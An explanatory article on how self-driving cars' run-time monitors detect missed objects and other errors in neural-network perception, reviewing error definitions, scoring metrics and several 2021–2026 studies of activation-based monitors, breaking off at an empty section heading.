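# How self-driving cars detect errors in their own perception

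## What a perception error is and how a car could notice one

Many times a second, a self-driving car computes a description of the road around it and plans a path that fits this description. Engineers call the first step perception, and deep neural networks now do much of it. These networks learn from labelled examples, and no collection of examples covers everything a car will meet. They sometimes detect a person where there is only a shadow, or miss a person who is there. Researchers have therefore built monitors, which are separate programs that check, while the car drives, whether the network's output is wrong. They use the term introspection for a perception system's run-time assessment of its own output.

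### From the sensors to the planner

*Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, a survey by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, divides an automated driving system into sensing, perception and control. Sensing collects camera images, radar echoes, and clouds of 3D points from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Perception turns these data into a list of objects and their positions. Control plans a path from the list and computes the steering and braking signals.

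Perception has several parts. The detector is the neural network that finds and labels road users in camera images or LiDAR scans. *Deep Transfer Learning for Intelligent Vehicle Perception* (2023) explains that a 2D detector puts a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object in a camera image, which does not give the object's distance or true size. A 3D detector outputs a box in space, using cameras, LiDAR or both. A tracker then links detections from one frame (one image or scan) to the next to estimate each object's speed and direction. Sensor fusion combines data from different sensors, before detection in some cars and after it in others. The planner receives the result.

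Suppose a self-driving car is driving down a shopping street. A delivery van has stopped at the kerb, a cyclist is riding ahead, another car is approaching in the opposite lane, and a pedestrian is stepping out from behind the van, visible only from the chest up. The detector reports the van, the cyclist and the oncoming car, but not the pedestrian. The tracker has no earlier detection of the pedestrian to carry forward. If the other sensors also miss the pedestrian, the planner receives a list of three correctly detected objects and plans a path as if the lane were clear.

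A missed object is a real road user that the detector did not report. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026), a study of a monitor for LiDAR detectors, calls this kind of failure silent because the planner gets no signal that an object is missing from the detector's list. Perception errors have contributed to deaths, including that of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### Where in the detector the pedestrian gets lost

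In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) examined two well-known camera detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, to find the step at which each missed object was lost.

The detector's first layers, called the backbone, turn raw input into features. The numbers that a network's layers produce for a given input are called activations. The detector then uses the backbone's features to mark out regions that might contain an object. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, Faster R-CNN keeps 1,000 such regions and RetinaNet works with 163,206. One small network adjusts the box around each region. Another, the classifier, scores the region for every class the detector knows and for "background", which means everything else. The detector drops all regions in which no class reaches a minimum score, which Miller and colleagues set at 0.3. It keeps only the highest-scoring box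 among heavily overlapping boxes of the same class. For each remaining object, it outputs a box, a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

An object can disappear at five points in this sequence:

- No region covers it.
- The adjustment moves a good box off it.
- The classifier assigns it to another class.
- The classifier assigns it to the background.
- A badly placed box with a higher score displaces a well-placed one.

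On COCO, a standard collection of photographs with 80 classes of object, Miller and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the labelled objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. Most often, the detector marked out a region around the object but classified it as background, which explained about 58% of the misses in Faster R-CNN and 78% in RetinaNet. These figures are not for traffic, and the main cause varies with the setting. When a person turned books, bottles and cups about in front of a robot, most misses came from confusion between classes. Still, the detector in the street scene most likely marked out a region around the pedestrian and then classified it as background.

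### Kinds of error and how researchers count them

A detector can also report an object that does not exist (a false detection), take the pedestrian for a cyclist (a wrong class), or put the pedestrian's box too far to one side (a wrong position). To tell these cases apart, researchers need a measure of how well two boxes agree. The usual one is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area that both boxes share ÷ area that the two boxes cover together

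IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose a human labeller has drawn a box 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall around the pedestrian. A detection of the same size, shifted 10 pixels sideways, shares 3,000 of the 5,000 pixels the two boxes cover, so the IoU is 0.6. With a shift of 20 pixels, the IoU falls to 2,000 out of 6,000, or 0.33. In most studies, a match requires an IoU of at least 0.5, so the second detection would not count as having found the pedestrian.

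*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for analysing detectors, uses IoU to sort errors. A detection that overlaps an object of another class by 0.5 or more has the wrong class. One that overlaps an object of the right class by between 0.1 and 0.5 has the wrong position. A detection is false if its overlap with every object is below 0.1. Duplicates and detections wrong in both class and position have their own categories. An object counts as missed only if no misclassified or misplaced detection accounts for it.

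Developers usually compress all of this into one number, mean average precision or mAP. They take one class, say pedestrians, collect the detections from all test images and rank them by confidence score. For every score *c* they compute

precision(*c*) = TP ÷ (TP + FP)  and  recall(*c*) = TP ÷ N

where TP is the number of detections with a score of at least *c* that match a labelled object, FP the number that match none, and N the number of labelled objects. Plotting precision against recall gives a curve, and the area under it is the average precision for the class. The mean over all classes is the mAP.

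A monitor has to answer a simpler question about each frame, which is whether the detector has failed in it. An error frame is one image or scan in which the detector counts as having failed, but studies define failure differently. *Per Frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2021) looks for frames whose own mAP falls below a critical threshold. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, a study of a camera monitor, object that averaging can hide a single missed person. For example, if a frame holds ten vehicles and five pedestrians, and the detector misses only one pedestrian and makes no false detections, average precision is 1.0 for vehicles and 0.8 for pedestrians. The mAP is the mean of the two, 0.9, and few thresholds would mark this frame as a failure.

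Keser and Knoll therefore compare the detections with the human labels object by object. They match each detection to the labelled object of the same class that it overlaps most, if their IoU is at least 0.5. An image is an error frame if any labelled object has no match. For LiDAR, Yatbaz and colleagues use distance instead of overlap in *TRIM*. An object counts as missed if no detection of the right class lies within 3 metres of it, measured along the ground. They consider only a strip extending 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side. Under these rules, 918 of their 6,019 test scans, about 15%, were error frames. A wider strip or a shorter distance limit would probably have changed that share, so figures from studies that use different rules may not be comparable.

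Both rules are also crude. If the detector classifies a pedestrian as a cyclist, the pedestrian has no matching detection, and the frame counts as an error just as if the detector had reported nothing, although a car may well brake for the supposed cyclist. False detections do not count, so a frame in which the detector reports an obstacle that isn't there can pass as error-free. The labels are also incomplete. Keser and Knoll show two false alarms on images in which the labellers had left out distant vehicles or a bicycle, and suggest that their monitor had picked up the incomplete labelling. But the detector had found those objects, so the alarms did not point to anything it had missed.

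### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Human labels exist only for recorded data, so a car on the road has nothing to compare its detector's output with. Many researchers instead ask whether an input resembles the training data. An input that does not is called out-of-distribution. The detector may receive many such inputs under a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian detector that was trained on summer pictures and is then used on people in winter coats.

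But the detector may easily find the people in winter coats and miss a half-hidden pedestrian on an ordinary sunny street like those that fill its training data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should be judged by the errors it catches, whatever the input looks like. They also doubt that anyone can say where unfamiliarity begins. When they brightened an image classifier's test pictures in steps, its accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. At the 80% step, the pictures already look odd, but rejecting them all would discard four correct answers for every wrong one.

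In their main experiment, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect unfamiliarity detector. They had assembled the test sets themselves, so they knew which pictures were unfamiliar and could simulate a monitor that rejected exactly those. They did this for two network architectures and 27 sets of unfamiliar pictures. When the unfamiliar pictures showed classes the network had never learned, it was bound to misclassify them all, yet the perfect monitor still caught less than 93% of the errors in the median case. The remaining errors were on familiar pictures. With blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated pictures, the monitor caught a smaller share of the errors and also rejected many pictures that the network had classified correctly. The 93% figure is weak evidence about cars, because the networks classified small pictures and the exact share of errors caught depends on how many familiar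 and unfamiliar pictures a test contains. But whether a picture is unfamiliar and whether the network misclassifies it are logically different questions, so even a better unfamiliarity detector will miss errors on familiar pictures. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that even the training data often contain examples that the trained network gets wrong. One network that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures.

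In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study runway detection for landing aircraft. They propose separate checks for whether the system is operating in the conditions its designers intended, whether the input resembles the training data, and whether the model is making an error. A car on a foggy motorway could fail the first check even if its detector still finds every vehicle.

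### What a monitor can read

Confidence scores can help a car notice false detections. Missed objects are harder to notice, because the detector reports scores only for the objects it detects. In the street scene, the van, the cyclist and the oncoming car may have scores of 0.97, 0.91 and 0.95, but the pedestrian isn't in the list and so has no score. The detector did compute a low pedestrian score for that region before discarding it, but it also correctly computed low scores for thousands of patches of tarmac and wall. The scores it does report are often too high. Ferreira and colleagues point out that softmax, the function classifiers commonly use to produce these scores, only rescales the network's outputs and was never designed to give meaningful probabilities.

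Traces of the pedestrian may remain inside the detector. Faster R-CNN has a separate part that proposes regions and rates how likely each is to contain an object. Miller and colleagues found that in every case where the classifier had labeled an object as background, this earlier part had proposed the region. The detector's internal activity can therefore hold information that its output lacks, which is a large part of the case for monitors that read activations.

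In their survey, Yatbaz and colleagues list four sources for a monitor: the raw sensor data, the intermediate results of the perception network (its activations), the network's output, or a combination of these. They then group monitors into four families by what they do with the source:

1. Confidence-based monitors raise an alarm when the network's confidence, often after a correction to make it more realistic, falls below a threshold.
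2. Performance-based monitors estimate how well the network is doing on the current input, for instance its mAP, and respond to a drop.
3. Inconsistency-based monitors compare several sensors or algorithms and treat disagreement as a sign of error, which fails if all of them miss the same object.
4. Monitors based on past experience store how perception fared in earlier situations or places and look up the most similar ones.

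Two surveys from 2025 divide the field differently. Ferreira and colleagues first distinguish between networks that learn to predict their own failures and external monitors, then sort the external monitors by whether they read the input, the internal layers, the output or other sensors. In *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner likewise use input, internal representation and output, plus combinations. This division matches the four sources in the older survey well, but it matches the four families less well because monitors that read activations appear in more than one family. The monitor by Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub predicts mAP from activations and counts as performance-based, while others compare activations with stored patterns and count as past experience. In *TRIM* (2026), Yatbaz and colleagues discuss "activation-space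 methods" as a separate group.

Researchers also disagree on vocabulary. Schotschneider and colleagues use "introspection" only for examining a network's internals, mainly to understand or debug the network, while the survey by Yatbaz and colleagues uses the term much more broadly. Ferreira and colleagues decline to say which approach works best. Studies evaluate their monitors in different ways and reach conflicting results, and several methods that had done well in their original papers did poorly in an independent comparison.

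### What an alarm sets off

An alarm is useful only if the car can respond to it. The survey by Yatbaz and colleagues describes two responses, depending on the level of automation. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions but a driver must be ready to take over, so the car can respond to an alarm by handing control back. At Level 4, the car cannot rely on a driver, so it can respond with a minimal-risk manoeuvre, a fallback such as stopping safely when it cannot continue.

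Ferreira and colleagues observe that a handover can be hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. They also describe milder measures, such as switching to a backup sensor or recomputing the prediction from a cleaned-up image. They add that most studies of monitors do not investigate what should happen after the alarm.

Regulators are meanwhile settling the terminology. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems, with common safety requirements and a shared validation method, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A May 2026 drafting proposal listed on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table.

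### How to score a monitor

Suppose researchers test a monitor on 1,000 frames, 100 of them error frames. The monitor raises an alarm on 90 of the error frames and on 180 of the other 900.

| | Error frames | Error-free frames | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| No alarm | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The missed-error rate is the share of error frames on which the monitor stays silent: 10 of 100, or 10%. Many papers give its complement, the monitor's recall, here 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of error-free frames on which the monitor raises an alarm: 180 of 900, or 20%. Precision is the share of alarms that are justified: 90 of 270, or one third. (The precision in mAP concerns a detector's boxes, while this one concerns a monitor's alarms.)

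Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If only 10 of the 1,000 frames were error frames, a monitor with the same missed-error and false-alarm rates would raise 9 justified alarms and 198 false ones, and precision would drop to about 4%. With a camera that takes ten pictures a second, a false-alarm rate of 20% also means roughly two false alarms every second, and no car could stop for each of them.

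Most monitors produce a risk score for each frame and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold reduces the missed-error rate but increases the false-alarm rate, so the figures in the table apply to only one threshold. To compare monitors across all thresholds, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that the monitor gives a higher risk score to a random frame with an error than to a random frame without one. The AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. A monitor with a good AUROC can still have too high a false-alarm rate at the recall that a car would need.

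These measures also show that confidence can be a poor guide to missed objects. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz and colleagues tested a baseline that rates a LiDAR scan as risky when the highest confidence score in it is low. Its AUROC was 0.436, which is below chance. They suggest the likely reason is that frames with errors tend to contain more objects, which tends to raise the highest score. The baseline's missed-error rate was only 1.6%, but that was because it raised an alarm on nearly every frame, including 99% of those without errors. More elaborate confidence methods might do better than this crude baseline.

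## Reading a camera network's internal activity to predict missed objects

Several research groups have trained monitors to find signs of missed objects in the activations of a camera detector's backbone. A monitor learns from recorded frames, where comparing the detector's output with human labels shows whether it failed, and then checks for similar activations while the car drives.

### Three numbers per channel

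Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub published an early monitor of this kind in 2021. The last layer of a backbone outputs a stack of grids, one for each of its channels. A channel responds to one learned visual pattern, and each cell of its grid holds the strength of that response in one part of the image. If f(x, y) is the activation in a cell and the grid has W × H cells, the monitor computes three numbers per channel:

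mean = Σ f(x, y) ÷ (W × H)

max = the largest f(x, y) in the grid

std = the standard deviation of f(x, y) over the grid

The mean is high when a pattern is widespread, the maximum is high when the pattern occurs strongly anywhere, and the standard deviation is high when the response is uneven. ResNet-50, a common backbone, has 2,048 channels in its last layer, so every image becomes a list of 6,144 numbers. A small neural network turns the list into a probability that the frame's mAP is below a critical threshold. Despite the paper's title, the network does not estimate the mAP itself.

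The researchers used two sets of labelled driving images common in this research: KITTI, from Karlsruhe, Germany, and BDD100K, from several parts of the United States. With a small backbone, the monitor's AUROC was 0.902 on KITTI and 0.820 on BDD100K. Using the detected objects' average confidence score instead gave AUROCs of 0.320 and 0.653. However, the monitor for the larger ResNet-50 backbone missed 34% of the error frames on KITTI and 48% on BDD100K at the chosen threshold.

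One baseline in the study was a count of the confidently detected objects, chosen on the expectation that crowded scenes would be difficult. Its AUROC on KITTI was 0.128 with the small backbone and 0.110 with the large one. An AUROC that far below 0.5 is still informative, because reversing a score changes an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*. A monitor that raised an alarm when the detector reported *few* objects would have reached 0.872 and 0.890, and the second figure is higher than the 0.846 that the activations achieved with the same backbone. On BDD100K the reversed count would have reached only about 0.63, well below the activations. The activations did hold useful information, but on KITTI the much simpler object count held nearly as much or more.

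### Pruning the activations

A list of means and maxima discards where in the image a response occurred. Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, gave their monitor the whole grids instead. They organised the work in four stages:

1. Train the detector on 60% of the images.
2. Run it on the other 40%, store the activations from the last backbone layer, and mark each frame as an error frame if its mAP is below 0.5. The result is an error dataset.
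3. Train the monitor on half of the error dataset.
4. Test the monitor on the other half.

Separating the first and second stages matters because a detector usually does better on the images it was trained on. A monitor trained on those images would have too few failures to learn from, and perhaps not the kind that occur on new images.

The researchers suspected that raw activations contain too much distracting detail. They borrowed a remedy from work on out-of-distribution inputs and set the weak activations to zero before the monitor reads them:

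x′ᵢ = xᵢ if xᵢ ≥ F⁻¹(p), and x′ᵢ = 0 otherwise

Here xᵢ is one activation, x′ᵢ is its value after pruning, and F⁻¹(p) is the p-th percentile of all the activations for that frame. If the 80th percentile is 1.7, an activation of 0.4 becomes 0 and one of 2.3 stays 2.3. About a fifth of the activations keep their values. A convolutional network, ResNet-18, then detects patterns in the remaining activations.

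The original method also had variants that scale up the surviving activations or replace them all with one constant. Neither variant helped in *Introspection of 2D Object Detection using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, a preliminary study by Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues. Scaling made the missed-error rate vary widely from one percentile to the next. With the constant, the monitor put most frames in the same class.

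The 2024 study compared pruned activations with unpruned ones and with its own implementation of the three simple statistics. It used Faster R-CNN and two detectors that find objects in a single pass, FCOS and YOLOv8. Each cell below gives the AUROC, then the missed-error rate.

| Images and detector | Simple statistics | Unpruned activations | Pruned activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, FCOS | 0.837 / 0.198 | 0.779 / 0.244 | 0.810 / 0.107 |
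| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.825 / 0.350 | 0.762 / 0.241 | 0.768 / 0.168 |
| BDD100K, YOLOv8 | 0.769 / 0.321 | 0.814 / 0.232 | 0.818 / 0.326 |
| KITTI, FCOS | 0.832 / 0.316 | 0.807 / 0.367 | 0.841 / 0.490 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.840 / 0.430 | 0.815 / 0.374 | 0.830 / 0.355 |
| KITTI, YOLOv8 | 0.901 / 0.207 | 0.856 / 0.306 | 0.920 / 0.083 |

### Why two monitors can both come out ahead

In the first row, the simple statistics have the better AUROC, which means they rank frames better across all thresholds. But at the single threshold each monitor used, pruning missed about 11 of every 100 error frames, while the statistics missed 20.

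Yatbaz and colleagues give more weight to the missed-error rate because, they argue, an overlooked error can be severe while an unnecessary alarm is a discomfort. That is reasonable, but they don't report how many false alarms accompany pruning's lower missed-error rate. They do report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over error frames and error-free frames: 0.739 for pruning and 0.753 for the statistics. If about half of the test frames were error frames (the study reports no significant imbalance on BDD100K), these scores imply false alarms on roughly 40% of error-free frames for pruning and 30% for the statistics. At ten error-free frames a second, pruning would raise about four false alarms per second and the statistics about three. With a lower threshold, the simple statistics would also miss fewer errors, and they might do as well as pruning for the same number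 of false alarms.

The missed-error rate of 0.107 also depends on using the 75th percentile. At the 70th and 80th percentiles, the rate was 0.231 and 0.237, worse than with the simple statistics, although the AUROC hardly changed. The 75th-percentile figures reappear unchanged in the comparison between methods, so the researchers seem to have chosen the percentile using the same test images. A different percentile might well have performed best on new images.

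Most of pruning's apparent advantage over simple statistics in an early comparison came from differences in setup. In their preliminary study, Yatbaz and colleagues compared pruning on BDD100K with the figures that Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub had published for the simple statistics, an AUROC of 0.795 and a missed-error rate of 0.476. Pruning did better on both measures. When the team later implemented the statistics themselves, on the same detector and with the same tuning, the AUROC of the statistics rose to 0.837 and their missed-error rate fell to 0.198.

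The KITTI numbers are also small. The missed-error rates for FCOS are all whole multiples of 1/98, which suggests that the test set held only 98 error frames. If so, pruning missed 48 of them and the statistics missed 31. For Faster R-CNN, the same reasoning gives 107 error frames, of which pruning missed 38 and the statistics missed 46. That eight-frame difference is weak evidence for choosing one method over the other.

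Pruning is also slower. On a workstation with a powerful graphics card, preparing the input took about 75 milliseconds per frame for pruning and 8 for the statistics. With a camera that takes ten frames a second, the car has 100 milliseconds for all the processing of each frame.

### How the error rule drives the score

All the figures so far depend on defining an error frame as one with an mAP below 0.5. Yatbaz and colleagues varied this threshold for YOLOv8, retuning and retraining the pruning monitor each time.

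| mAP threshold | KITTI: AUROC | KITTI: missed-error rate | BDD100K: AUROC | BDD100K: missed-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.950 | 0.065 | 0.865 | 0.389 |
| 0.5 | 0.920 | 0.083 | 0.818 | 0.326 |
| 0.6 | 0.841 | 0.365 | 0.798 | 0.386 |
| 0.7 | 0.638 | 0.443 | 0.750 | 0.284 |

On KITTI, with the same detector and images, the method's performance falls from excellent to not far above chance as the error threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.7. At 0.4, only frames in which the detector did very badly count as errors, and these look quite different from the rest. At 0.7, the error frames include many that differ from an error-free frame by one distant car. The proportion of error frames also changes, which the researchers consider part of the explanation. They chose 0.5 as a compromise, which may be best for training but was not based on what is dangerous on the road.

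In one of the study's KITTI scenes, Faster R-CNN misses a cyclist whom the car might hit, yet the frame still counts as error-free. How much a single miss lowers the mAP depends on how many objects share its class. The study sorts all road users into two classes, vehicles and people, and counts this cyclist as a vehicle. Suppose a frame shows eight cars, one cyclist and one pedestrian, and missing either the cyclist or the pedestrian could kill someone. If the detector misses only the cyclist and makes no false detections, average precision is 8/9, or 0.89, for vehicles and 1.0 for people, so the mAP is 0.94. If it instead misses only the pedestrian, average precision is 1.0 for vehicles and 0 for people, so the mAP is 0.5.

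The paper also states that the monitor misjudged the cyclist scene. For a frame labelled error-free, a misjudgement means that the monitor raised an alarm. If both of the paper's statements are correct, the evaluation counted a justified warning as a false alarm.

The stricter rule of Keser and Knoll, under which any missed object makes an error frame, avoids this. But it brings in the size of the crowd. If a detector misses each object with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one miss among *n* objects is

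1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is about 10% for two objects and 64% for twenty. A monitor could then score well by recognising busy streets, without any sign of a particular missed person. Under the mAP rule the effect can run the other way, since one miss weighs more when a frame holds few objects. This may be part of the reason why a low count of detections was such a good warning sign on KITTI in 2021. (The other part is simpler: a detector that misses objects reports fewer of them.) A monitor trained under one rule may therefore have learned almost the opposite of a monitor trained under the other.

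### Layer Feature Attention

The monitors from 2021 and 2024 mainly read the last layer of the backbone. Keser and Knoll argue that this wastes information. Early layers respond to fine detail such as edges and textures, and later ones to larger structures and whole scenes. Their monitor, Layer Feature Attention (LFA), reads four layers and learns how much weight to give each.

It first averages every channel over the whole image. For layer ℓ this gives a list of numbers fℓ, with 256 entries for the first layer and 2,048 for the fourth. A learned matrix Wℓ and a learned offset bℓ convert each list to a common length:

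zℓ = LN(Wℓ fℓ + bℓ)

LN stands for layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers to a standard range. The monitor then puts a learned summary vector z_cls in front of the four layer vectors and adds a learned marker e to each, so that later steps can tell them apart:

Z⁰ = [z_cls, z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄] + [e₀, e₁, e₂, e₃, e₄]

The five vectors pass through one transformer block, the building unit of most current language models:

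Ẑ = Z⁰ + MHSA(LN(Z⁰))

Z¹ = Ẑ + FFN(LN(Ẑ))

In the first step, multi-head self-attention (MHSA), each vector takes in a weighted mixture of all five. In the second, a small feed-forward network (FFN) processes each vector separately. A last small network, the MLP, reads only the updated summary vector Z¹₀ and outputs two scores, one for "error" and one for "no error":

ŷ = MLP(LN(Z¹₀))

The weights that the summary vector gives to the layers are

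α = softmax(q Kᵀ ÷ √d)

where q is a query computed from the summary vector, K holds one key for each of the five vectors, and d is the length of a key. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight, and softmax makes the weights add up to 1. They offer a rough view of which layers the monitor relies on.

Keser and Knoll tested LFA on Faster R-CNN and on DETR, a detector itself built on a transformer. Each cell again gives the AUROC, then the missed-error rate.

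| Images and detector | "SF" baseline | Last layer | Last layer, pruned | LFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.854 / 0.181 | 0.891 / 0.060 | 0.887 / 0.060 | 0.912 / 0.210 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735 / 0.313 | 0.793 / 0.199 | 0.772 / 0.456 | 0.842 / 0.199 |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.798 / 0.419 | 0.774 / 0.333 | 0.770 / 0.388 | 0.805 / 0.132 |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.701 / 0.165 | 0.697 / 0.042 | 0.699 / 0.068 | 0.716 / 0.031 |

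LFA has the best AUROC in every row. Pruning, which looked useful in 2024, lowers the AUROC in three of the four rows and never improves the missed-error rate.

The monitor in the last row misses only 3.1% of errors, but with an AUROC of 0.716, it can't catch the other 97% without raising many false alarms. If the curve of recall against false alarms has its usual bowed shape, the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of error-free frames that trigger an alarm, is at least 1 + recall − 2 × AUROC, which here is 54%.

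With DETR on KITTI, the situation is reversed. LFA ranks frames best, but it misses 21% of the error frames, while the plain last-layer monitor misses 6%. Keser and Knoll suggest that DETR was so accurate that there were few error frames, and that this imbalance can favour simpler monitors at a single threshold. But if F1 has its usual meaning, their figures imply that about 60% or more of the frames were error frames. The last-layer monitor's F1 score of 0.952 and recall of 0.940 give a precision of about 0.963, and its AUROC of 0.891 implies a false-alarm rate of at least 5% at that recall. Precision can be that high with that many false alarms only if error frames are this common.

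The threshold setting is probably a better explanation. By the same arithmetic, the last-layer monitor raised nearly three times as many false alarms as LFA. LFA was running at a higher threshold, and lowering it would have caught more errors. It is unknown whether LFA would have caught as many errors as the simpler monitor at an equal number of false alarms, which a developer choosing between them would need to know.

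Keser and Knoll also replaced parts of LFA to see what each contributes, using Faster R-CNN on KITTI. The AUROC was 0.820 when they averaged the four layers with equal weights and 0.821 when they joined the four lists end to end, compared with 0.842 for the full version and 0.793 for the last layer alone. So more than half of the gain comes from reading several layers, and the learned weights add the rest. The missed-error rate changed more, falling from about 0.28 to 0.20, and the researchers see this as proof that attention is essential. But F1 stayed at 0.70, so precision must have dropped, from about 0.68 to 0.62 by the same calculation as before. The monitor caught some of the extra errors simply because it raised more alarms.

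The published text does not make clear which features Keser and Knoll used in their "SF" baseline. They describe it as *softmax features*, meaning the detector's confidence scores, and cite Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub for it. In the 2024 study, however, SF stands for *statistical features*, the means, maxima and standard deviations that Rahman's team proposed. If the baseline used confidence scores, LFA has never been compared with these simple statistics, which had the best AUROC in half of the 2024 comparisons. If it used the statistics, only the description is wrong.

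### Small, distant and dimly lit objects

LFA was motivated by the idea that early layers hold the detail needed to notice small or half-hidden objects. The attention weights provide little support for this. On KITTI, the second layer received a weight of 0.50, and the third and fourth shared the rest. On BDD100K, the third layer received 0.67. The first layer, which holds the finest detail, received almost no weight on either dataset.

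The averaging step may be partly to blame. A pedestrian 16 pixels wide and 40 pixels tall covers 0.2% of an image of 640 by 480 pixels, so the activations at that spot contribute about 0.2% of each channel's average. Whatever the first layer registers there is nearly lost before the attention step begins. The maximum, which the 2021 monitor also used, does not dilute a small object in this way. A low attention weight is also not proof that a layer is useless, and nobody has published LFA's results with the first layer removed. (Monitors for LiDAR detectors have made use of early layers too, but there the input is a cloud of points and the layers hold different things.)

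A direct test would be to sort the error frames by the size of the missed object and give the missed-error rate for each group. Keser and Knoll report no such figures, and neither do Yatbaz and colleagues, who instead discuss four KITTI scenes:

- In one, Faster R-CNN finds all the cars but misses pedestrians and cyclists. The monitor notices.
- In another, FCOS and YOLOv8 miss a single distant person who is close to other, correctly detected objects. The monitor stays silent for both detectors.
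- In the scene with the overlooked cyclist, the monitors for FCOS and YOLOv8 do notice misses of small objects that stand apart from others.
- In the last, Faster R-CNN misses a pedestrian on the street, and a cyclist and another pedestrian in poor light. The monitor reports no error.

From these scenes the researchers conclude that low light and small objects, which are hard for detectors, are also hard for the monitor. This is plausible, and worrying because the monitor would then tend to fail when the detector does. But the researchers picked the scenes as illustrations, and four scenes are too few to estimate how often this happens.

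Results by object size are hard to find even in more recent work. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) feed their monitor three sets of features that the detector uses for small, medium and large objects, but their main results combine people of all sizes. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of LiDAR detection, separates near objects from far ones. However, it examines whether the boxes a detector reports are wrong, so it leaves out any car that its first network misses.

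In *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026), the detector EfficientDet missed a larger share of far objects than near ones on every dataset tested. The study counted an object as missed only if EfficientDet gave it no box with a confidence of at least 0.1. Lowering the confidence threshold to 0.1 would not recover these objects, and a monitor that looks for low-confidence detections would find none for them.

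The labels are also least reliable for small objects. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had crowds of annotators relabel KITTI, which raised the number of labeled objects from 39,597 to 63,348. When they checked a sample of images, 41.5% of all visible objects had no label in the original. That figure overstates how many objects were missed through carelessness, because it includes areas that KITTI's makers had deliberately excluded from evaluation. Most of the missing objects are small. Of the 22,710 that the original labels lacked, only 961 are at least 40 pixels tall and were agreed on by annotators with high confidence.

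Missing labels affect both the training and the testing of a monitor. In training, a frame in which the detector misses an unlabelled distant pedestrian counts as error-free, so the monitor learns not to raise an alarm in such cases. In testing, an alarm on such a frame counts as false. Penquitt and colleagues did not relabel BDD100K, so it is unknown how common these gaps are in its labels.

### Whether the inside adds anything to the output

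A monitor that reads activations needs access to the detector's internals, which a supplier may not grant. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) examines whether such access is worthwhile for two parts of a driving system other than the detector.

One test used LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes from camera images. A frame counted as a failure if the lanes were on average more than half a metre out of place. A monitor that read the network's internal features reached an AUROC of 0.780. One that read only the finished lanes, including their confidence scores, lengths and curvature, reached 0.825, and one that read both reached 0.811. A second test used VAD, a network that plans the car's path. A monitor that read VAD's internal features reached 0.868, while one that read the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached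 0.924. Adding the internal features to the second monitor brought no measurable gain.

The audit also showed that the driving command alone could predict one kind of failure, a planned path that heads in the wrong direction, with an AUROC of 0.795. Such failures are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so a monitor can score well just by recognising a turn. Among sharp turns, every monitor was close to chance. A camera monitor could similarly score well just by recognising crowded streets. Reporting its AUROC separately for frames with few and with many objects would reveal this.

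These results do not carry over directly to missed objects. LaneSegNet's failure measure covers only lanes that the network found, and the finished lanes naturally contain a lot of information about their quality. A missed pedestrian leaves no entry in the detector's output, so there is more reason to read the network's internal activity. Still, after these results, studies need to show that doing so works better than reading the output. The 2024 study did include a monitor that read the number, size and confidence of the detected boxes along with some image properties, and its AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.67. But that monitor put most frames in a single class, which suggests that its training had failed, so it is a weak baseline.

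In 2021, Rahman and colleagues also trained a monitor on features from a network that had learned to classify everyday photographs and had no connection to the detector. On KITTI, this monitor's AUROC was 0.851 with the small detector backbone and 0.831 with the large one, compared with 0.902 and 0.846 for a monitor that used the detector's own activations. The gap was wider on BDD100K, at 0.744 and 0.734 compared with 0.820 and 0.795. Much of these monitors' performance seems to come from identifying images that are difficult for any detector.

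### Predicting which object is missing

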